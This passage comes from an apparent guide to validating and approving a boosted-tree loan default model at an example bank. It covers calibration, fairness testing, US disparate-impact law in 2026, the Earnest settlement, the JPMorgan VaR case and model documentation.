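The observed default rate is 720/20,000, or 3.6%. If next year's borrowers behave the same way, the shortfall on a year's lending is

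£600 million × (0.036 − 0.030) × 0.60 = £2.16 million

or about £2.2 million. The bank should expect to lose nearly £13 million a year instead of £10.8 million. The observed rate is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.3% to 3.9%, so the shortfall could plausibly be anywhere from £1.2 million to £3.1 million.

Borrowers do not default independently, however, because they share the same economy. Suppose the bank's default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, which is 80 defaults in a group of 20,000. The combined standard error is then √(24² + 80²), or about 84, and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors. The test therefore rules out bad luck with individual borrowers but not a bad year. A permanent error requires a correction to the model, while a bad year may not. The difference matters less to the assessor, because the bank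 loses the money either way if it sets interest rates using 3.0%.

### Why good ranking can coexist with this error

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every borrower is 1.2 times as likely to default as the model predicts, multiplying every prediction by 1.2 would correct the error but leave the AUROC unchanged.

This kind of error can arise in development. Because defaults are rare, developers sometimes train a model on equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters. The model may rank borrowers well, but its raw predictions are far too high, and developers have to scale them down to the true default rate. If they use the rate from an unusually good year, all the predictions will be too low.

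Validators can learn more by dividing the loans into bands. The table shows two ways 720 defaults could arise, with 4,000 loans in each band.

| Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults, case A | Actual defaults, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| 1.0% | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| 2.0% | 80 | 96 | 80 |
| 3.5% | 140 | 168 | 140 |
| 8.0% | 320 | 384 | 440 |
| Total | 600 | 720 | 720 |

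In case A, the bank could multiply every prediction by 1.2. In case B, doing so would overcharge four-fifths of its customers, because the model is wrong only about the riskiest fifth, of whom 11% default instead of 8%. The bank would do better to correct the predictions for that band or accept fewer people from it. The bands rank in the same order in both cases and total defaults are the same, so the bank could not tell which remedy to use from the AUROC by itself or from the overall default rate.

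Smaller bands make it harder to detect errors. In the safest band of case A, the gap of four defaults is less than one standard error, so on its own it could easily be due to chance.

### Comparison with a challenger model

A challenger model can help explain the calibration error. For the loan model, validators could build a simple scorecard from the same training data and test it on the same 20,000 loans.

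If the scorecard predicts 710 defaults, the fault is probably in how the developers built the boosted trees. If it predicts 605, both models have missed the same thing, most likely a change in the economy or in the type of applicant. A challenger built from another source, such as credit bureau scores, can help show whether the cause is instead a fault in the data the two models share.

Examining the cases in which the models disagree is also useful. Suppose only the loan model would accept 1,000 of these borrowers, and only the scorecard would accept another 1,000. If 4% of the first group and 7% of the second defaulted, the loan model made the better choices, even though it underpredicted defaults overall. An assessor could conclude that the bank should keep the loan model and correct its probabilities.

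### Robustness to changed inputs

Validators test robustness by changing the inputs and recalculating the predictions. This is useful for boosted trees because their predictions change in steps. For example, a model might predict a risk of 5.6% for an applicant who earns £24,990 and 4.8% for an otherwise identical applicant who earns £25,010. If the cutoff is 5%, the bank would reject the first and approve the second because of a £20 difference in income.

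A simple measure is the share of decisions that change:

share changed = decisions that differ after the change ÷ all decisions

Suppose validators lower every stated income by 5% to allow for applicants who exaggerate. If 1% of decisions change, the model is fairly robust to this kind of exaggeration. If 12% change, the bank has a reason to verify incomes before relying on the score. A low percentage is not always good, because a model that ignored income altogether would produce no changes.

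Changing several inputs at once is often more realistic than changing one at a time. Someone who loses their job has a lower income and may also use more of their credit limit and miss a payment. The Bank of England expects developers to test such plausible scenarios and to find the boundaries within which the model performs acceptably. Validators review that evidence and add their own tests where it is insufficient.

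The loan model has no input for the unemployment rate, so it gives an applicant with the same income and debts the same prediction in a boom and in a recession. If the default rate rose to 4.5% in a recession, the bank would lose £5.4 million more than the model predicts. Testing on loans from good years would not reveal this error, but the assessor can include it in the assessment as a known limitation.

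### Approval rates and less discriminatory alternatives

Fairness tests often start with the ratio of approval rates between two groups:

ratio = approval rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose the bank accepts 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one ethnic group (50%) and 780 of 2,000 from another (39%). The ratio of the two acceptance rates is 0.78. Many analysts compare this ratio with 0.80, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring decisions. It is not a legal limit for lending. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.83, so the bank cannot be sure whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80.

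A low ratio shows that outcomes differ but not why. The groups may differ in income and debts, or the model may overstate the risk of one of them. Validators can check the second possibility by testing calibration within each group. If the model predicts that 4% of the 780 borrowers will default and only 3% do, the bank may be rejecting people from that group whom it should accept. But the gap is 8 defaults, with a standard error of 5.5, so it could be due to chance. Small groups are the hardest to test, and the bank may not know who belongs to them. US rules limit what lenders may ask about race, for example, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

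Whatever causes a difference in approval rates between groups, developers can look for a less discriminatory alternative, a version of the model that serves the same purpose with a smaller difference. They train many versions with different inputs and settings, then compare their accuracy and approval rates on later loans.

| Version | AUROC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.780 | 0.78 |
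| Without postcode | 0.779 | 0.85 |
| Without postcode or account statements | 0.765 | 0.92 |

Removing postcode lowers performance by only 0.001, well within the range that Lin and Wang got by changing only the random seed. The third version is harder to judge, because its loss of 0.015 is probably real and could mean more loans to people who cannot repay. Validators can estimate that effect, but whoever approves the model decides which version to use.

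As with any search over many versions, developers need fresh data to confirm the improvement. Picking a version because of its effect on one racial group could also lead to a claim of intentional discrimination, because it takes race into account.

### Disparate impact under US law in late 2026

The example bank lends in the UK, where the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is therefore unlawful unless the lender can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

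The American equivalent is disparate impact, whose legal position changed in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. Under this test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its practice had a discriminatory effect it could not justify.

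On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from its Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Intentional discrimination remains illegal.

Two groups are challenging the rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and it took effect on 21 July, according to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback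 of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

The central dispute is whether ECOA permits disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the Act lacks the wording that typically supports such claims, and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. NCLC points to 50 years in which Congress, the courts and regulators, including earlier CFPB leaders, accepted them.

State law can still make a lender liable, as the CFPB acknowledged when it finalised the rule, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains in Effect*. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade association, reports that Illinois and New Jersey have moved to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including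 those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

Mortgage lenders must also follow the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 the US housing department, HUD, proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulation under that Act. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that withdrawing it would keep the Act's protections in place but leave their interpretation to the courts, and could make them harder to enforce.

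A bank that lends in many states has good reason to keep running fairness tests despite the federal rule. The courts could restore the effects test, some states have kept their own, and fairness tests can also reveal creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts settled a case about such testing with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, on 10 July 2025. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The details are in the settlement agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations, and the settlement is not an admission.

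The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. One of its models, for refinancing student loans, used the average default rate of former students at the applicant's college. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points because of this, according to the office. An applicant with a good income and no missed payments could therefore get a worse score because of how others from the same college had repaid their loans.

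Although the case is about AI underwriting, the refinancing model started as a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen by hand, and Earnest stopped using the college default rate in September 2017. A simple model can raise the same problem as a complex one. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans partly to replicate the earlier lending decisions. Replicating past decisions is a particular danger with machine learning, because an algorithm trained on them can learn their biases, and a validator who measures how well it reproduces them will rate it highly.

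Other allegations concerned the rules and people around the models. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. Until 2018, underwriters could override the models' recommendations, with no written policy on exceptions. Validators who tested only the models would have missed both problems.

Earnest agreed to test its underwriting models and automatic rejection rules for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also stop using the college default rate and college rankings. The attorney general brought the case under the state's consumer protection law but relied partly on disparate impact under ECOA, an argument the 2026 federal rule rejects.

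### Explanations of refusals

ECOA and Regulation B still require American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, despite the removal of the effects test. The reasons must be accurate and must be the principal ones.

Earnest's alleged failures show how the reasons given to refused applicants can be inaccurate. Employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, did not include all the educational inputs the models used. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes that model produced no reason, and an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant without knowing how it had reached that result. Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice.

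Validators can test whether the stated reasons for refusals are accurate before a model goes live. They can compare the list of available reasons with the list of inputs, which would have exposed the gaps in Earnest's list. They can also sample refusals and change the input behind each stated reason to a typical value. If 200 notices give high debt as the main reason, but lowering the debt hardly changes the prediction in 30 of them, those 30 need investigation. Some may be wrong, while in others debt may matter only in combination with another input. Shapley values can help to rank the reasons if the ranking is stable and the reference group is sensible.

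A model that predicts well but produces wrong reasons for its decisions carries a legal risk that accuracy figures do not show. The bank can reduce this risk by fixing the explanations or choosing a simpler model.

### Models from outside suppliers

If a bank buys its loan model instead of building it, the supplier may refuse to share the code or training data. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge this but say the same principles apply. They suggest that the bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and that either its own staff or an outside party can validate it. The Bank of England wants each firm to confirm that the supplier has validated the model to the firm's own standards, and to validate its own use of the model.

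A bank can run many of the tests without seeing inside the model. It can send the supplier the 20,000 past applications, compare the scores with the actual outcomes, and calculate the AUROC, the calibration error and the approval ratios. It can also build its own challenger and change the inputs to test robustness. Testing 10 inputs at five values each for 1,000 applicants requires 50,000 scores, so the bank should agree on access and price before it signs the contract.

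The results can overstate the model's performance if the supplier trained it on the same loans. Many suppliers pool data from several lenders or credit bureaus, which may include the bank's own customers. Validators should ask when the training data end and test only on later loans. They should also check that the supplier scores past applications using only information available at the time, because today's credit file may already show the default.

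Without the code, validators cannot reproduce the model, and they may not discover how it handles a rare combination of inputs that nobody thought to test. A summary of the training data by age, region, income and type of loan would at least show roughly how many borrowers resembled the bank's own, without revealing trade secrets. An independent expert could also inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and report to the bank, although the bank should check who pays the expert and what the supplier allowed them to see.

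The supplier may also change the model between the test and the launch. The bank can save 500 test applications with their scores and resubmit the applications on launch day. If any scores differ, the bank is probably about to use a different version from the one the validators tested.

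## The approval decision and the risk that remains

After the validators report, the approver, in this case a committee, decides whether the bank may use the loan model and on what terms. The decision depends on the validators' findings, the model's tier and how much model risk the board will accept.

### Residual risk

The Federal Reserve and other federal banking agencies acknowledge that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation. A validation report reduces this residual risk only if someone acts on its findings.

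A control reduces the remaining risk only by the losses it prevents. Suppose a bank lends £60 million to self-employed borrowers, and its model underpredicts their default rate by two percentage points. If the bank loses 60% of the amount lent to borrowers who default, the extra loss is £720,000 a year. If underwriters review these applications and catch half of the extra defaulters, £360,000 of that loss remains. An approver who assumes the review catches all of them will rate the residual risk too low. A sample of past reviews, with the outcomes of the loans, would help the approver judge how well the review works.

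Some of the remaining risk has not been quantified. The validators found that the model underpredicted the default rate by 0.6 percentage points, which would cost about £2.2 million a year. But they could not test how well applicants the bank used to reject would have repaid. The approver has to consider that uncertainty too, even though it appears in the report as a missing result rather than a bad one.

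### The board's model risk appetite

The Bank of England expects each bank's board to set a model risk appetite, a statement of how much and what types of model risk the bank will accept. It should include thresholds for acceptable performance, a tolerance for errors, and limits on model use and exceptions, and each board chooses its own numbers for these.

Suppose the example bank's board allows a tier 1 model to underpredict defaults by up to 10% of the predicted rate, and a tier 3 model by up to 25%. It also caps the total cost of known errors across all the bank's models at £5 million a year. The loan model is in tier 1, and its prediction of 3.0% was 0.6 points too low. That is an error of 20%, which is twice the tier 1 limit but within the tier 3 limit. If known errors in the bank's other models already cost £3.5 million a year, the loan model would also push the total over the cap,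 to nearly £5.7 million.

The board needs to set such limits before the results arrive. Otherwise, a committee that sees a 20% error while the lending department is waiting to launch may well decide that the error is tolerable.

A breach does not automatically mean that the bank should reject the model, because it would then need another way to choose borrowers. In the validators' comparison, the loan model's choices led to 30 fewer defaults among 20,000 loans than a simple scorecard's. Over a full year's lending, that is 90 fewer defaults and a saving of £540,000, which the bank would give up if it used the scorecard instead.

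### What an approver can decide

The table shows an approver's main choices, with an example of when each might suit the loan model.

| Decision | What the bank may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Use the model for its stated purpose | The default rate on later loans is within the board's tolerance |
| Approve with conditions | Use it if named people complete certain work | Developers must correct the predicted default rates |
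| Restrict | Use it only for certain loans or amounts | No loans longer than five years, because the validators tested none |
| Reject | Not use it | The model depends on debt collection records that new applicants don't have |
| Grant a temporary exception | Use it until a set date although it fails a requirement | An urgent need arises before validation is complete |

A committee can attach both a condition and a restriction to the same approval. For a condition to be useful, the committee should state who must do the work, by when, and what evidence will show that it is finished. It should also state what happens if the work isn't finished on time, for instance that the approval lapses. The approver's work continues after the meeting, because the Bank of England makes the approver responsible for ensuring that the bank acts on validators' recommendations.

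Exceptions need more care than restrictions because a bank that grants one is knowingly breaking its own rule. The Bank of England counts four situations as exceptions: using a model without approval or validation, using it outside its intended purpose, continuing to use it despite persistently poor performance, and using it when its results are inconsistent with actual outcomes. For performance exceptions in material models, a bank should define in advance the largest deviation it will tolerate. It should apply controls, such as an alternative model or more frequent monitoring, when deviations exceed the thresholds it has set.

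### Correcting the predictions or capping the lending

The committee considers two responses to the 0.6-point error. One is to recalibrate the model by multiplying every predicted default rate by 1.2, which raises the average from 3.0% to 3.6%. The other is to leave the predictions alone and lend no more than £300 million a year through the model. The cap halves the estimated shortfall:

£300 million × 0.006 × 0.60 = £1.08 million

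or about £1.1 million. That would bring the cost of known errors across the bank below the board's £5 million limit. But borrowers would still default 20% more often than the model predicts, so the bank would still charge them too little for the risk.

Recalibration removes the average error if future borrowers behave like those in the test. It does not change how the model ranks applicants, so it cannot fix a poor ranking. It can also change predictions that were already right. If the model is wrong only about the riskiest fifth of borrowers, predicting that 8% will default when 11% do, multiplying every prediction by 1.2 raises theirs to only 9.6% and makes the rest too high. Over a year's lending, the bank would have 168 more defaults in the riskiest group than it predicted, at a cost of about £1 million, and would overcharge its safer customers.

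The next table shows the error in the bank's loss estimate under each response, assuming the same share of borrowers defaults in every case.

| Actual default rate | No change | Recalibrate by 1.2 | Cap at £300 million | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% (the test covered a bad year) | Correct | £2.2 million too high | Correct | £1.1 million too high |
| 3.6% (as in the test) | £2.2 million too low | Correct | £1.1 million too low | Correct |
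| 4.5% (a recession) | £5.4 million too low | £3.2 million too low | £2.7 million too low | £1.6 million too low |

The cap does better than recalibration in a recession because it halves the loss from every error, including those nobody has found, while recalibration corrects only the error the validators measured.

The cap is expensive, though. If each borrower who repays brings in £500, the 30,000 loans the bank no longer makes would have earned about £14.5 million and lost £6.5 million through defaults. The bank would therefore give up about £8 million of profit to avoid an unexpected loss of £1.1 million. It could make those loans using the scorecard instead, but would then depend on the scorecard's predictions.

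A narrower limit can protect the bank at much lower cost. The model has been tested least on applicants with a recent missed payment, most of whom the old rules rejected. In the earlier example, accepting 5,000 of them led to £3.3 million of unexpected losses. If the bank accepts at most 500 in the first year, the same error costs £330,000, and the bank finds out how such borrowers repay.

On these figures, the committee should probably approve the model if the developers recalibrate it before launch and the bank limits lending to people with a recent missed payment. A general cap on lending would make more sense if the validators could not explain the error or suspected other errors.

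The validators should check the correction on loans that were not used to set it. Loans made in November 2025 have just turned a year old. Among 5,000 of them, there would be 180 defaults at a default rate of 3.6% and 150 at 3.0%. The standard error is about 13 defaults, so one month's loans can give a useful indication but not a firm answer.

The committee also has to decide whether to change the cutoff. If the bank rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 5% and keeps that cutoff after recalibration, it will start rejecting people whose original prediction was between 4.2% and 5%. Moving the cutoff to 6% would accept the same borrowers as before and change only their prices and the loss forecast. Either policy can be sensible, but the committee should choose one deliberately.

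### Post-model adjustments

Developers can build the factor of 1.2 into the model, or the bank can multiply the model's output by it afterwards. Both methods give the same predictions but are subject to different controls. A material change to the model requires new testing, including a comparison of the old and new outputs with actual outcomes. A correction to the output is a post-model adjustment. The Bank of England includes overlays (amounts that managers add to or subtract from a model's result) and overrides in this category.

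An adjustment is quicker to make and easier to reverse, which helps when the bank isn't sure whether the error is permanent. It is also easier to misuse, because managers who dislike a result can adjust it until it suits them. The Bank of England therefore expects banks to record why they made each adjustment, how they calculate it and when they will reduce or remove it. For material models, someone with sufficient authority must approve the adjustment. Reports used for decisions should show the results with and without the adjustment.

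Showing both figures also helps prevent double counting. If the pricing team had already noticed the high default rate and added its own 20%, the two corrections would raise the predicted rate to 4.3%, and the bank would overcharge its customers.

Every adjustment needs an independent review, with larger adjustments reviewed more thoroughly. For the factor of 1.2, reviewers would first check whether the data are sound and whether the loans it was based on still represent the bank's borrowers. They would also check whether the reasoning makes business sense and whether the results are plausible. For example, multiplying a predicted risk of 85% by 1.2 gives an impossible 102%. The bank would reject such an applicant anyway, but the method is clearly unsound at high risks. Multiplying the odds of default instead of the probability avoids this problem.

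The reviewers must also look for the reason the model needs an adjustment. If the developers scaled the model to the default rate of an unusually good year, they should correct the model and end the adjustment. If the cause is a weak economy, the adjustment may be temporary. The Bank of England wants banks to set triggers that lead to validation and repair when an adjustment lasts too long, and to treat repeated adjustments for the same weakness as a possible sign of bad model design. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies mention overlays as one response to a model that no longer performs as expected, but they do not describe a similar procedure.

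### Use before validation is complete

Suppose a flood damages thousands of homes, and the bank wants to offer emergency repair loans within two weeks. The developers have adapted the loan model, but validating the new version will take two months.

In the United States, SR 26-2 allows banks to use a model before it has been validated when the need is urgent, with limits or closer monitoring to compensate for the missing validation. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also suggest paying closer attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether the use is appropriate.

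For the repair loans, a limit on lending would protect the bank better than monitoring. If the bank lends at most £10 million a month for three months, and the default rate turns out to be five percentage points higher than predicted, the extra loss is £900,000. The bank can calculate this without knowing how likely the error is. Monitoring would show little in three months, because most borrowers who default within a year will not have done so yet, although missed first payments could give an early warning of fraud or very poor lending.

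The Bank of England would treat the same decision as a temporary exception, and for a material model it also expects a post-model adjustment. For example, a lender might add two percentage points to every predicted default rate until the validators finish. SR 26-2 sets no time limit, so an American bank should set its own end date. Otherwise the validators may turn to other work while the bank keeps using the model to lend.

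The approver also needs to ask whose need is urgent. Flooded households cannot wait two months for a loan, but the lending department can usually postpone a launch date it chose itself.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's experience in 2012 shows how a conditional approval can fail. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case in detail and quotes at length from the bank's own task force report. The model estimated value at risk (VaR), the amount a portfolio might lose in a day at a given level of confidence. It applied past market movements to current positions and did not use machine learning. At the 95% level, losses should exceed VaR on about 12 or 13 trading days a year.

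The bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Its staff thought the existing VaR model overstated the portfolio's risk, and they had some evidence. According to Patrick Hagan, who developed the replacement, losses had not exceeded the old model's figure on any day in the previous year. But Hagan had never designed a VaR model before, worked with the traders, and felt pressure from a supervisor to finish quickly.

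In January 2012, the traders' purchases pushed the office over its VaR limit of $95 million and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million while they waited for the new model. The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model on 30 January. The office's VaR for its 27 January positions was $66 million under the new model and $132 million under the old one.

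The reviewers knew the model had serious weaknesses when they approved it. They had found mathematical and operational problems, and had noted that staff calculated VaR on spreadsheets by a manual, "error prone" process. They had done only limited testing against past results because the office lacked the data for more. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but the task force found that the reviewers did not compare the two models' results.

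The approval came with action plans, including one to automate the calculation. The reviewers had asked for completion dates, but nobody set any. The office never completed the plans, and neither the reviewers nor its own risk staff checked whether the office had automated the calculation. The OCC later concluded that the plans contained essential requirements that the bank should have met before using the model.

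Another fault came to light only after the losses. The spreadsheet was supposed to calculate relative changes in correlation estimates and in hazard rates, which express how likely a company is to default in a short period. It should have divided each change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. If a hazard rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, for example, the spreadsheet gave a relative change of 0.2/4.2, or 4.8%, instead of 0.2/2.1, or 9.5%. The task force said this error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may explain only part of the VaR's fall from $132 million to $66 million.

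The bank made matters worse by leaving the office's limit at $95 million, despite a recommendation to lower it to $70 million. A limit on a model's output becomes looser when a new model produces lower figures. By the end of March the portfolio's net size had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion. The bank withdrew the model in May, and the trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

JPMorgan denied that it had changed the model to let the traders take more risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the traders pressed for quick approval because they wanted to end the breach. Emails support this view. After a risk manager predicted that the new model would bring the office well under its limits, the head of the trading operation told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

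Stricter approval might not have prevented the losses. Under the old model, the office would have been over its limit from mid-January until May, which would have given managers repeated reasons to intervene. But they had already responded to one breach by raising the limit. In March, a risk manager dismissed another model's estimate of a possible $6.3 billion loss as "garbage".

The case is still strong evidence against letting a bank use a model on the promise of later repairs, at least when those repairs affect whether its output is correct. The old model was available, so the bank did not need to hurry. The example bank's committee should likewise require developers to correct the predicted default rates before launch. It could reasonably allow more time for a condition that does not affect the predictions, such as a clearer user manual.

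### Supervisory permission for capital models

A bank needs its regulator's approval, as well as its own, for a model that it uses to calculate regulatory capital. At the time of the JPMorgan case, US banks needed the OCC's written approval before using an internal model to calculate capital for market risk, but not before using one only for internal risk management. In November 2012 the OCC found that JPMorgan had used some VaR models without the required approval, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

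Supervisors have a direct interest in the models a bank uses to calculate its capital, because a bank that underestimates its risk will hold too little. As long as nothing goes wrong, the bank benefits from the error because it can lend more with the same capital. Its own approvers may therefore feel less pressure to find such an error than one that costs the bank money immediately.

The example bank can use the loan model to accept or reject applicants without asking the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). It would need permission to use the model's default probabilities in its capital calculation, and its existing permission does not cover any model it may build later. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) adds a sentence to SS1/23 stating that the expectations in SS1/23 are not conditions for internal model approval. A bank could therefore follow SS1/23 closely and still fail to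 get permission, or get its first permission before it fully meets those expectations.

The European Central Bank (ECB) added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models on 28 July 2025. The guide explains how the ECB interprets the rules for models banks use to calculate capital for credit, market and counterparty risk. The new section is meant to ensure that machine learning models are adequately explainable and that their performance justifies their complexity. The ECB (2025) says banks had asked for clarification.

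The same revision clarified the responsibilities of senior managers and the management body for making sure an application is ready before the bank submits it, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB revises guide to internal models* (2025). This makes it harder for them to leave a complex model entirely to specialists. *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, reports that the ECB has since updated the guide again but kept its expectations on machine learning, which also cover data standards.

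The evidence that justifies using a complex model for lending may not justify using it for calculating capital. The loan model's main advantage over a scorecard is that it ranks applicants better, which reduces defaults. A capital calculation also depends heavily on how accurate the predicted default rates are, and the loan model's prediction was about 17% below the actual rate. If the scorecard's prediction was much closer to the actual rate in the same test, the bank would have a good case for lending with the loan model but a weak one for using its uncorrected probabilities to calculate capital.

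## What the written record must contain

The written record should let another expert understand how the loan model works, reconstruct its tier and see why the committee accepted the remaining risk. The committee members who approve the model know their reasons, but within a year or two some will have left and the rest may remember the meeting differently.

For example, the lending department might ask in late 2027 to raise the limit on borrowers with a recent missed payment from 500 a year to 5,000. If the file contains only the limit, a new committee may take it for routine caution and raise it. If the file also records that the bank has little repayment data on these borrowers, and that underpredicting their defaults could cost £3.3 million on 5,000 loans, the committee will know to ask how the first 500 repaid.

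### Four documents

A bank can organise its records in many ways, but it helps to keep four documents apart, because they have different authors and readers.

Developers write the development file, which the Bank of England expects to cover the sources and quality of the data, the technique and its mathematics, the tests for monitoring the model later, and the model's limitations. OSFI also wants the file to explain how to set up and run the model, which experts contributed their judgement, and how that judgement affected the output. For example, if a credit manager persuaded the developers to leave out loans from early 2021 because many borrowers then had payment holidays, the file should name the manager, state how many loans were left out and show how the predictions changed.

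In the validation report, validators record what they tested, what they found and what they could not test. Under OSFI's guideline, the report ends with an overall recommendation on approval, and the bank documents what it did in response.

The third document contains the risk assessment and the approval decision. OSFI describes approval as judging whether the model is suitable for its intended use and whether the rating and the assessment of residual risk are right. OSFI lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them, or if the people responsible justify using it anyway. That justification belongs in this document, since the validators may have recommended something else.

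The inventory entry is a short summary. Staff can search the entries for all the bank's models, so if a credit bureau announces a change to its records, the bank can find every model that depends on those records.

Keeping four separate documents makes it easier to see who reached which conclusion, but the documents can contradict one another. If the developers recalibrate the loan model and update only their own file, a pricing analyst who consults the inventory will still find the old predicted default rate of 3.0% instead of 3.6%. The bank can prevent this by keeping each fact in one document and linking to it from the others. For a minor model such as the phone forecast, all four documents could fit on a page or two.

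### What supervisors ask for

The Bank of England sets the most demanding test for a development file. An independent third party with the relevant expertise should be able to understand how the model operates, identify its main assumptions and limitations, and replicate its estimates and results. For a model from an outside supplier, the documentation need only be detailed enough for the bank to validate its own use of the model. A bank can try out the test by giving the file to a validator who has never seen the model and noting every question the validator has to ask the developers, since each one points to a gap in the file.

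The Bank of England's inventory covers models in use, under development and decommissioned. For each model, it should include the purpose, intended and actual use, assumptions, limitations, operating boundaries, validation findings and any outstanding repairs. It should also show who is responsible for validation, when they last did it and how often they will repeat it.

OSFI gives a more exact list. For every model that a bank identifies, even one of negligible risk, it requires six items: an identification number, a name and description, the risk rating, the owner, the developer, and whether the model came from inside the bank or from a supplier. If the risk is more than negligible, the bank must add eleven:

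- the version and the date it went into use
- the reviewer and the approver
- the data sources and any dependencies on other models
- the approved uses and the limitations
- the date of the latest review, the date of the next one and the monitoring status

A bank could fill in all seventeen fields without explaining why the model is in its tier or why anyone approved it. The Bank of England's list for the inventory has the same gap. This is a good reason to keep a separate risk assessment instead of relying on the inventory.

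American banks now have much less guidance on what to record. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies describe a comprehensive inventory as common industry practice and say that an effective one contains enough information to understand model risks, individually and in aggregate, but they do not list any fields. They cover documentation in two sentences, saying that adequate documentation supports risk management, for example by helping a bank keep operating and track recommendations, responses and exceptions.

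The 2011 guidance went further, calling for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand its operation, limitations and key assumptions. The model inventory it described included recently retired models, and it suggested recording restrictions on use, sources of inputs, exceptions to policy, the dates of completed and planned validation, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. It also advised banks to give developers incentives to write good documentation, because people who know a model well may not see the point of describing it.

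The EU's AI Act will make documentation a legal duty once its postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. If the example bank used the loan model at its Irish branch, it would be both provider and deployer, because it built the model and put it into service itself. It would have to prepare the technical documentation before first use, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years after that first use.

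A good development file would already contain much of what the Act requires, such as the design choices, the origin of the training data and the test results. The Act also requires metrics for potentially discriminatory effects, the accuracy for particular groups of people, an assessment of the human oversight needed, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Banks may keep all this with the records that financial services law already requires.

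### A completed record for the loan model

The table shows how the risk assessment and approval decision might look in summary. The dates and some of the thresholds are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Personal loan default model, version 2; boosted trees, built by the bank |
| Purpose | Predict the chance that an applicant for a personal loan of up to five years will default within one year, to decide applications and help set interest rates |
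| Prohibited uses | Loans over five years; business loans; regulatory capital; treating the one-year rate as a lifetime rate |
| Exposure | £600 million a year, 60,000 loans; each percentage point of unpredicted defaults costs £3.6 million |
| Scores and reasons | Exposure 2 (between £100 million and £1 billion); purpose 3 (decides who gets credit); complexity 3 and opacity 3 (boosted trees); data 2 (no outcomes for rejected applicants) |
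| Tier | 1 (average score 2.6; cutoff 2.5) |
| Data limits | Training loans date from 2021–2023; few borrowers had a recent missed payment; no test in a recession |
| Findings | On 20,000 loans from July–October 2025, 600 predicted defaults and 720 actual ones; AUROC 0.78; ratio of approval rates for two ethnic groups 0.78, or 0.85 without postcode |
| Conditions before launch | Developers remove postcode and recalibrate; validators check the result on November 2025 loans by 29 January 2027, or the approval lapses |
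| Limit in use | At most 500 borrowers with a missed payment in the past year, during the first year |
| Residual risk | Accepted; if 4.5% defaulted in a recession, losses would be £3.2 million above the corrected forecast |
| Owner | Head of personal lending |
| Approver and date | Model risk committee, 18 December 2026 |
| Next review | By 17 December 2027 |
| Triggers for an earlier review | Actual defaults more than 10% above the prediction; comparison websites supply over 30% of borrowers; any new use, data source or version |

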